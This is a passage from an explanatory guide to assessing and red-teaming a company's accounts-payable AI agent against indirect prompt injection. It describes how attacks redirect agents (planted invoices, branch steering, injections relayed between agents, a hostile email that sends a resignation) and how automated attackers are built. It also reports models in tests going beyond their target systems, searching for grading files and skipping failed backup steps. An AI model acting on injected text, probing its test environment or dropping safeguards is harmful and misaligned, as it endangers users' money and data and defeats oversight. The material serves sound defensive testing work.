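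The same researchers found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. For example, inserting an untrusted value into longer text made the value count as trusted. They wrote computer-checked proofs that Randori's interpreter doesn't have this kind of flaw. The proofs don't cover cases where the planning model grants too many exceptions.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole program before it runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as making no payment until a match has succeeded. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how, and the model tries to repair the program. Checking beforehand avoids a task failing halfway through, after it has sent emails or changed records.

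Agents that call other agents need extra care. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. It got the information from a database agent and asked a third agent to send it. All three used CaMeL. An injection in the database didn't change the first two agents' programs, but the main agent pasted the summary, including the injection, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it also emailed the data to an outside address.

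The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately. Across the five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero; the average for agents without CaMeL was 12.9%. In the test on professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs with many alternative branches, such as one for when a cookie notice appeared. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

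*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes a different approach, a system called SARA, which lets the agent read outside text and plan as it goes while a separate check records any text that urges an action. Once such text has appeared, every proposed action with real effects must fit the user's request, and each value in it must come from that request or from an earlier authorised step. The attacker's account number would fail because it first appeared in a passage urging a payment, even if the agent saw the same number again later.

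The researchers compared CaMeL and SARA on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks on which most earlier defences did badly. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 41% | 67% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88% | 72% | 81% |
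| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 25% | 56% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 49% | 67% |

Attacks succeeded at most 0.28% of the time against CaMeL and 0.63% against SARA, compared with 16 to 33% against the unprotected agents. The attacks used four fixed wordings. An attacker who adapts the wording might do considerably better against SARA, because its checks rely on a model's judgement. Nasr and colleagues found this with other defences. CaMeL separates the plan from the data, and that separation doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. Both models in the table are small and old, and stronger ones would probably lose less performance.

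CaMeL's results on AgentDyn are uncertain. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites the benchmark's creators as finding that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, and says CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. Differences in those policies may explain why the table shows 25 to 49% rather than zero.

### What these designs do not prevent

Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay a bill as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request, and the agent did what the user had asked. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same case with CaMeL and excluded it from the attacks they meant to prevent. Software that tracks where a value came from can refuse every payment based on the file, but it can't distinguish a false bill from a real one.

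The accounts-payable agent has the same weakness when its only evidence is what a supplier says. Suppose the packaging firm bills for 500 boxes but delivers 400. The invoice matches the order, the account is correct, and every value has the right label. Only a delivery record or someone in the warehouse could reveal the shortfall.

False content can also make a program take the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already had a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The researchers tested extra checks, such as having a second model examine the screen, but an attacker may be able to deceive both models.

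A user's instructions can also defeat CaMeL's protection. In one test, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. CaMeL's privileged model then wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using any of the tools. Without policies to stop it, whoever wrote the file had control of the agent.

### When strict limits defeat the purpose

A company could reasonably ask why it needs an agent if the agent may do only what someone has foreseen. The fall from about 70% to 37.5% of banking runs gives this objection some support.

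How much it matters depends on what the user leaves open. *AutoDojo* sorts 60 AgentDyn tasks by this. In 18 of them, the request specifies everything. In 30, the actions are clear but some details, such as a recipient, have to come from the data. In the other 12, the agent has to find out from the data what to do. These are benchmark tasks, so the proportions may differ in a company's work.

Planning in advance should cause few problems in the first 18 tasks. It can still work in the 30 tasks with open details, but a policy that rejects every outside value will block many of them. The company then has to name a trusted source for each detail, such as the supplier's record for account numbers, or ask a person. The objection is strongest for the last 12 tasks, because nobody can write a complete plan in advance when the steps depend on what the agent finds.

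Paying invoices is mostly routine. Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, and the restricted agent pays 900 and passes the other 100, such as those from new suppliers, to a clerk. The company keeps most of the saving from automation, and the clerk sees the invoices most likely to be fraudulent. Conventional software now does much of the work, but the model still reads the invoices, which that software does badly because every supplier lays them out differently.

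A fixed plan would remove most of the agent's value in work where each discovery determines the next step, such as investigating a software fault or researching a new market. A company can instead let the agent choose its own steps inside a sandbox that has no confidential data and no way to publish anything or make payments. A person can then review the result before anyone acts on it. If a task requires confidential data, open-ended reading and immediate action together, none of these designs makes it both safe and fully automatic.

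## Checking what the supplier has tested and disclosed

The kitchen-equipment company can change its payment tool, but it can't retrain the model inside its agent. How often that model follows malicious instructions in an invoice depends partly on how the developer trained it, and customers have to judge the training mainly from published documents. The agent's supplier and the model's developer are often different companies, so the customer needs information from both. For example, a software firm might sell an accounts-payable agent built on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

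### How developers train models to resist injection

One method teaches the model to rank instructions by source, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. Developers assemble examples in which two instructions conflict, such as a standing rule to pay only accounts on record and an invoice that names a different account. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranking source and treating document text as information rather than as instructions. The method relies on the role labels in the prompt, so it has the weakness that Ye and colleagues found, in which the wording of a tool result can make the model mistake it for a user's message.

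Developers also train models against realistic attacks, including some written by people. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which participants write injections against leading models. Developers can learn from the ones that work, but people write attacks slowly.

Automated attackers can produce far more injections. Google DeepMind (2025) described using one to write injections meant to extract sensitive information, then training Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. It reported a lower attack success rate with no significant effect on ordinary tasks. Performance on ordinary tasks matters because a model could become very resistant by ignoring every request in a document, even reasonable ones.

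In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker it had built to test Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward when an attack works and gradually produces more attacks like it. Before settling on an injection, it can try a draft in a simulator, which runs the target agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent against the successful attacks and adjusts the safeguards around it.

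In one attack found this way, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made it send the user's resignation to their boss instead. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't, so OpenAI may find some attacks first. It can't know which ones its attacker has missed, though. The company said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

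OpenAI has since extended the approach with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

### What OpenAI has published

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model or agent and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes two tests of indirect injection.

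The first test used attacks from GPT-Red. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of them, compared with 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are averages over single queries, and OpenAI does not state which safeguards were on or whether the attacker revised its attacks during the test. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them that the results are no longer very informative.

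For the second test, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, covering programming, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. With safeguards on, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the attacker couldn't adapt them to Astra.

Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of its predecessor's against GPT-Red, but about a third against the competition attacks. Some of that difference comes from counting single queries in one test and 15 tries in the other. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, so the model may have learned to resist that attacker's methods better than injections in general. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, which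 is a better check of general resistance.

The card also includes a test relevant to payments that involves no injection. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases, or 4.3% when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. A buyer who looks only at injection results would miss the risk that an agent pays the wrong firm by mistake.

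### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, has more detail. It covers several settings and gives most results with and without "probes", filters that inspect tool results for injected instructions. The browser test instead used auto mode, which combines these filters with the automated approver for tool calls.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Tries per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Attack success without injection safeguards | With them |
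|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's competition attacks, 37 scenarios | 15 | No | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not tested |
| Programming, 40 scenarios, earlier attacker | 200 | Yes | 9.26% of tries | 2.05% of tries |
| Programming, same scenarios, stronger attacker | 200 | Yes | 56.87% of tries | 12.80% of tries |
| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 | Yes | 0.07% of tries | 0.07% of tries |
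| Using a browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | No | 2.64% of tries | 0% with auto mode |

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, carried out the adaptive tests. It had already trained on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Anthropic calls this "deliberately permissive", because a criminal usually doesn't know a company's exact set-up and risks detection with every try. The 56.87% is therefore a stress-test result and doesn't measure the chance that a real attack will succeed.

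Professional testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. None worked in the 110 scenarios with auto mode on. Those scenarios weren't a random sample of everything the agent might encounter. Even if they had been, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

The accounts-payable agent works through connectors and doesn't operate a screen, so the test results for tool use are the most relevant. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.0% for tool use after 15 tries, compared with 4.1% for operating a computer. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's adaptive tests cover only programming and operating a computer, so a buyer of an invoice agent would have to ask for an adaptive result for tool use.

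A company should look up the system card for the model version its agent uses, which may not be the latest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. The new system card has its own section on prompt injection, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What is known about Google's models

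Google also tests its models with automated attackers. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes attackers that try to make a model reveal private information from a conversation they haven't seen. An injection scores well only if it works across many conversations. This is harder than making a model misbehave in some way, and closer to what a thief would want.

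Even a good testing method is of little use to a customer if the supplier doesn't disclose the results. According to VentureBeat, the model card for Gemini 3 described it as Google's "most secure model yet" and gave improvements relative to earlier models, but no absolute attack success rates. Without those rates, a customer can't tell whether a model that fails half as often as its predecessor fails on 40% of attacks or on 0.4%.

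Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes an absolute figure for a later Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. In Gray Swan's test, which used a fixed set of attacks, an attacker had a 9.2% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the publicly available version, which may have had extra safeguards.

Google has since released newer models, which the 9.2% does not describe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a still stronger model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October. A company considering an agent built on Gemini 4 should ask for the specific model's attack success rate, broken down by setting and number of tries.

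### Why these figures can't be ranked

Fable 5.1's 1.0%, Astra's 8.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% are the closest thing to a fair comparison here, since all three come from Gray Swan and allow 15 tries. Fable 5.1's figure is much lower than the other two, but any ranking is tentative because the test conditions differed. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's used 1,804. Astra had its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 had no filters specifically for injection, and the state of Gemini's safeguards is uncertain.

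The choice of attacks also affects the result. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several of the models in its competitions. Models that took part tend to do worse on the benchmark because people wrote some of the attacks specifically for them, so a model that didn't take part can look safer. Anthropic therefore leaves the models that took part out of its comparison.

Even the same model's result can change between cards. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 in 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September it reported 4.8%. The newer benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, so the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 had become easier to deceive.

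The strength of the attacker can matter more than any of this. In the programming tests of Fable 5.1, the attack success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% when Gray Swan used an attacker that had trained for longer on more varied attacks, even though the model and the 40 scenarios stayed the same. If one developer had published the first figure and a competitor the second, a buyer might have concluded that the first developer's model was six times as resistant.

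Developers also count success in different ways. The 9.26% is the share of tries that succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With filters on, the share of successful tries fell to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. The number of scenarios is closer to what a company needs to know if an attacker can keep sending invoices, as the earlier calculation for repeated tries showed.

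Security results from different suppliers can't always be compared, as an example from spring 2026 reported by VentureBeat shows. OpenAI reported a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5's resistance to known attacks, where higher is better. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time against one of its browser agents across 129 browser scenarios before safeguards were applied, where lower is better. Converting 0.963 into a failure rate of 3.7% would not make the two results comparable, because the tests are different.

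A test result may not describe the model named in the title. Fable 5.1 has separate filters against misuse for hacking and biology, and when one of them blocks a request, an older model can answer instead. In the first programming test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

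That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the requests that triggered the filter may have contained different kinds of attack. Customers get the same substitution in Anthropic's products, so the combined figure is the right one for them. But the filter would probably trigger much less often in an invoice agent than in programming work, so the result could be quite different.

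### What has improved since 2025

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a 2025 Gray Swan test, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. In the September 2026 test, the rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1% for one try and 0.7% for ten. Resistance has clearly improved, but the amount is uncertain because the two tests used different attacks. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attacks also supports an improvement.

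Security can get worse from one release to the next. VentureBeat noted that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from its predecessor's 0.998. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5's safeguards were less effective at blocking injections than before, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The analysis also found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

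A card's summary can still give a better impression than its tables. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic correctly describes the model as its most robust to date on Gray Swan's benchmark. But in the card's first programming test, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of tries against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5, an existing Anthropic model, so the newest model is not the most resistant in every setting.

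A favourable test result can also become outdated quickly. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Opus 5 "may have solved" injection in browsers, because no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios. In the newer set of 110 scenarios, attackers succeeded against the same model in seven with safeguards off, but still in none with auto mode on.

A very low attack success rate can also mislead because it is an average. A rate of 0.1% may mean that one injection in a thousand succeeds against nearly every company with the same agent, while the other 999 always fail. An attacker needs to find only that one, and Anthropic points out that they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target.

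### What most suppliers leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more than most agent suppliers. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented in the 2025 AI Agent Index, only 4 had a system card for the agent itself. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing.

A supplier that publishes nothing may have tested its agent thoroughly, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. They cover what was public at the end of 2025, and suppliers may have published more since. But a buyer can't use undisclosed test results until the supplier agrees to share them.

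A card for the underlying model doesn't fill the gap, because the customer needs results for the finished agent. Suppose a software firm builds the accounts-payable agent on Fable 5.1 and adds its own instructions, mailbox connector and payment tool. Anthropic has not tested that combination. The firm may have left out the filters that produced Anthropic's better results, or given the model a tool that turns a small mistake into a lost payment.

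### What certificates cover

Suppliers often answer security questions with a certificate. Many business customers ask for SOC 2, which is technically a report by an independent accounting firm on the supplier's controls. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report examines whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also examines whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

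A SOC 2 report can show that the supplier removes former employees' accounts and investigates security alerts. This matters because an attacker who breaks into the supplier doesn't need prompt injection to compromise the agent. But SOC 2 does not require anyone to test whether text in a document can redirect an agent. The report may also not cover the agent, either because it predates the agent or because the supplier limited it to another product.

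ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check whether an organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and set up a process for monitoring and improving them. If a supplier had identified prompt injection as a risk and planned a response, the auditor would check that the supplier followed its process, but would not normally attack the agent to test it. Two suppliers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's agent was much easier to redirect.

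The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents, in 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability and data protection, among other areas, and requires tests of resistance to hostile inputs, including prompt injection. Outside testers must repeat these tests at least every three months. The company also works on insurance for AI agents, which gives it a reason to want realistic tests, but it has a commercial interest in companies seeking the certificate.

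Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires testing for the problem in the accounts-payable example. But a customer can't learn from the certificate alone how many tries the testers had, whether they adapted their attacks, or which tools the agent could use. The test report should contain those details, so the customer should ask for it along with the certificate.

### Questions to put to a supplier

The buyer should send questions before signing the contract, when the supplier has the most reason to answer. The questions should name the agent's task, such as handling payments, because a supplier can truthfully answer a general question about security without mentioning that task.

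| Question | A useful answer | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the agent use, and what happens when you change it? | The exact version, advance notice of changes, and a promise to repeat the injection tests first | "We always use the latest model." |
| How often do injections succeed against the whole agent in work like ours? | Results for the agent with its connectors, including the number of tries and how many scenarios had at least one success | The developer's best figure for the model alone |
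| Did the attackers adapt, and did you train against the same attackers? | Results from an adaptive attacker that played no part in training | "We block 99% of known attacks." |
| Which safeguards were on, and will we have them by default? | Results with and without each safeguard, and the settings in the customer's own plan | A result for a configuration the customer can't buy |
| Who outside your company has tested the agent? | The tester's name, the date, what the test covered and which problems remain | A SOC 2 report or a certificate that doesn't cover injection |
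| If an injection succeeds, what can the agent still do? | Limits that ordinary software enforces, such as paying only accounts on record | "The model is trained to ignore malicious instructions." |
| How do you handle a newly discovered injection flaw? | A contact for reports, a deadline for telling customers, and an account of an earlier case | "We have never had an incident." |

The sixth question matters most for the kitchen-equipment company, because a limit on the payment tool protects the £4,180 even when the model follows the instructions in the invoice.

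A supplier is right to withhold working attacks, and it may reasonably want a confidentiality agreement before sharing a test report. It can still disclose the attacks' success rates, the number of tries and which safeguards were on without helping an attacker much, as OpenAI and Anthropic do publicly. A small supplier may admit that it hasn't run an adaptive test, which is more useful than a vague assurance because the customer then knows that it has to arrange the test itself or give the agent less to do.

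## Testing the agent before it goes live

A supplier's test results, even good ones, come from its own configuration, with its own instructions and connectors. The kitchen-equipment company needs to test its whole accounts-payable agent, with the tools and permissions it will have when it handles real invoices, to find out what text from an outsider can make it do.

### Choosing harmful outcomes and building a safe copy

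The test starts from the map of sources and sinks. For each path that matters, the company writes down a harmful outcome that software can check. For example, a script can check after every run whether the payment queue contains an account number that isn't in the supplier's record. "The agent misbehaves" is too vague to check this way. Other harmful outcomes for this agent include an email that gives one supplier's prices to somebody else, and a false account number in the agent's notes.

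Some harmless outcomes are also worth including, such as looking up a supplier that has nothing to do with the invoice. A model may refuse an obviously harmful action even when it would follow an outsider's instructions, so a test with only harmful goals can hide the weakness. An attacker might also be able to build a harmful result out of several harmless-looking steps. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used only harmless goals of this kind. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tried to make it record a blood pressure reading.

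Testers need a copy of the agent with the model version, instructions, connectors, filters, approval steps and permissions planned for launch. The suppliers are invented, and the mailbox can't send anything outside the company. The copy should use the real payment tool, so that any checks in the tool still run, but the payments should go to a dummy service instead of the bank. If the file-sharing tool will use an employee's login, the test login needs the same access to dummy files as the employee has to real ones, including a dummy salary folder.

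The copy has to be isolated from live systems. In the hacking tests Matsuoka described, AI models went beyond the systems they were supposed to attack. The copy should also contain no clues about the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes biology tests in which some models searched their environment for information about how they would be graded. Reflection's own model, Beam, looked for files whose names suggested expected answers. The searches found nothing useful. But an agent that finds a folder of injection tests beside its invoices might behave more carefully than it would in live use.

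### Attacking the copy and recording what it does

Testers place hostile text in one of the agent's five sources at a time to know which source caused a result. Testing the notes takes two runs, one to plant a false account number and one to process a genuine invoice. Testers should clear the notes before each of the other tests, because text left over from one attack could affect the next.

Testers can't reliably tell from an agent's replies whether an attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. In a successful attack, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and gives the user a normal-looking summary that omits it. Testers should therefore log every tool call with its arguments, along with network requests and changes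 to files and notes.

Testers should also record how far each failed attack got. In the email contest that Hashmi and colleagues analysed, 0.72% of attempts achieved the attacker's whole goal. Another 0.98% got past the defences and triggered a tool call, but with the wrong content or destination. Some of those might have worked with a small revision, so a company should treat them as findings.

Results also depend on how testers judge success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language-model judge, but only 15.4% according to a rule-based check. Testers also need to agree on whether an attack counts only if the agent finishes the user's task as well. Nasr and colleagues required this in their contest for human attackers, but their automated attackers only had to achieve the injected goal. For a payment agent, any payment to a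 wrong account should count, whatever else the agent did.

An agent that never paid anyone would pass every test so far. So the company also needs to run a few hundred past invoices through the copy, with all the controls on, and compare the results with what its clerks did. The sample should include awkward cases, such as new suppliers and delivery charges missing from the order. Some runs should include an attack, because an injection that fails to redirect a payment may still stop the agent from doing its job.

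Testers should also make tools fail during the test. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave seven models tasks that included a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. When the researchers made the protective step fail, the agent went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16%). With random failures, it did so in 9 of 247. None of the runs involved hostile text. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still completed the task, so a tester who checked only the final result would have passed them. For the accounts-payable agent, testers could make the supplier database unavailable and see whether the agent pays the account listed on the invoice instead.

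### Fixing what fails, and testing again

Testers can check some controls without involving the model. For example, if the payment tool is supposed to accept only accounts on record, they can directly send it a request to pay an account that isn't on record, which simulates a completely deceived model. The tool is ordinary software, so it should reject every such request, and a single accepted one reveals a flaw. Models and filters give varying results, so testing them takes many more tries.

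When an attack succeeds, it is better to remove the path it used, for example by changing the payment tool, than to add a warning to the agent's instructions or update the filter to recognise the attack's text. The warning and the filter update are quicker, but either may stop only that attack. After the change, the testers should repeat the original attack and try new ones on the same path.

A fix can appear to work by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already succeeded, many failed against the same model. If an attack works half the time, one failed rerun after a fix is very weak evidence that the fix worked. If the fix had done nothing, five reruns would still all fail about 3% of the time.

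The agent needs another test whenever its model, instructions or connectors change. A full test each time would be expensive, but the company can save every attack that has worked and run the collection automatically after each change to check whether an old weakness has come back. A new model, or a connector that adds a source or a sink, also needs testing with new attacks.

### Four ways to find attacks

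A company can test an agent by red teaming, in which authorised people or programs act as attackers. It can also use a ready-made benchmark or learn from public competitions.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Whether a change made the agent better or worse against known attacks | Whether new attacks would work |
| Automated red teaming | How resistance falls as an attacker makes more tries | Attacks that the attacking program doesn't think to try |
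| Human testers | Weaknesses peculiar to the company's own set-up | A precise success rate, because people make few tries |
| Public competition | The range of attacks that hundreds of people can find, and how models compare | How the company's own agent would do |

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers tested filters and CaMeL, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a user's task with a task that an attacker wants the agent to do. The cases reuse the same tasks, so passing all 629 is weaker evidence than passing 629 unrelated cases.

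AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a defence. It is much less useful as evidence that an agent is safe because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, its original fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Andy Zou of Gray Swan, speaking about several benchmarks of this kind, warned that a good score on fixed tests can give "a false sense of security" (Zou, 2025, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*).

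Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a much stronger automated attacker. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see each other's best attempts. They had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the target model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every try by the strongest attacker:

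| Target model | Resisted 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These results are for the models alone, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The attacker's goals were also harmless, so a model might have resisted more often if asked to steal something. Despite these limits, the difference between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models is large, and so is the effect of giving the attacker more tries.

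The attacker also improved when it could learn from earlier successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 tries in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each scenario with no saved strategies. The share fell to 5% when the attacker could save a strategy after each success and use it in later scenarios. A company that hires a new tester every year without passing on the earlier findings gives up this advantage.

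Another comparison in the same research shows how much the results depend on the test. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in about 89% of the new scenarios within 150 tries. A version of the same attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or 7.5%, but in that test it had 25 tries, the goals were openly malicious, and Google's external defences were on. A vendor could present either figure as the model's resistance to "adaptive attacks".

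### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a competition that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data or taking a forbidden action. They made about 1.8 million attempts against agents based on 22 models, across 44 simulated deployments.

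More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. On average, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks through the chat 5.7%. Both averages are calculated per user session rather than per attempt, which is probably why they are higher than 3.4%. For a company whose agent reads outsiders' documents, the gap between the indirect and direct rates matters more than either rate.

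Those models are now old, and later ones did better in the next competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. It covered only indirect injection, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions used different scenarios and rules, so the lower rates don't measure how much models improved.

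A low attack success rate can still mean that many tasks are vulnerable. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt in 200, but they found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. Attacks that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so attacks that have beaten a strong model make a harder test. Gray Swan has published its testing software without most of the attacks, but offers to run the full set against a model on request.

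The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because better attackers might have found more, and Google DeepMind's automated attacker later did well against models that had resisted attacks from the competition. Fewer than 1% of those attacks now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

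*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government centre CAISI, discusses the same data. CAISI values competitions because, unlike fixed tests, they involve people who keep inventing attacks, as criminals do. It also notes that more capable models weren't consistently more resistant to attacks, so a company can't choose a safe model by its general ability.

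A separate 2026 competition, which Lambda ran with the University of California, Berkeley, looked at whether attacks carry over between kinds of work. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes 1,433 winning attacks, many of which used the same approach against very different agents. One approach made an expenses agent accept a false approval and an industrial supply agent order 50 times too much. Testers of an invoice agent should therefore also borrow ideas from attacks on customer-service and programming agents.

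### How many clean tries are enough

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts on the accounts-payable agent and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

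p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 clean tries, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The exact values for other numbers of tries are:

| Tries without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that gives way to one attack in four could still block all ten attacks in a demonstration. Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high for an agent that can move money, because an attacker who sent 100 hostile invoices would have a 63% chance of at least one success. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, makes the same point about agents that run often.

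One success in 300 tries raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. To support a claim of "below 1%" after one success, the testers would need about 470 tries in total. If the company fixes the flaw, it has to start the count again rather than delete the success and keep the other 299 results, because those results describe the agent before the fix.

The formula also assumes that the tries are independent, and repeats of the same attack are not. If the testers run 30 different attacks ten times each, the 300 results may be little better than 30 tries as evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. The limit for 30 tries is 9.5%.

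Above all, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. When Kurakin and colleagues based their attacker on Gemini 3.7 Flash, it failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, with 150 tries at each, so by the formula, the success rate for such scenarios should be below 3%. An attacker based on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of tries, and in 34% with 320. The 3% limit was correct for the weaker attacker, but a company may face a stronger attacker than the one it tested.

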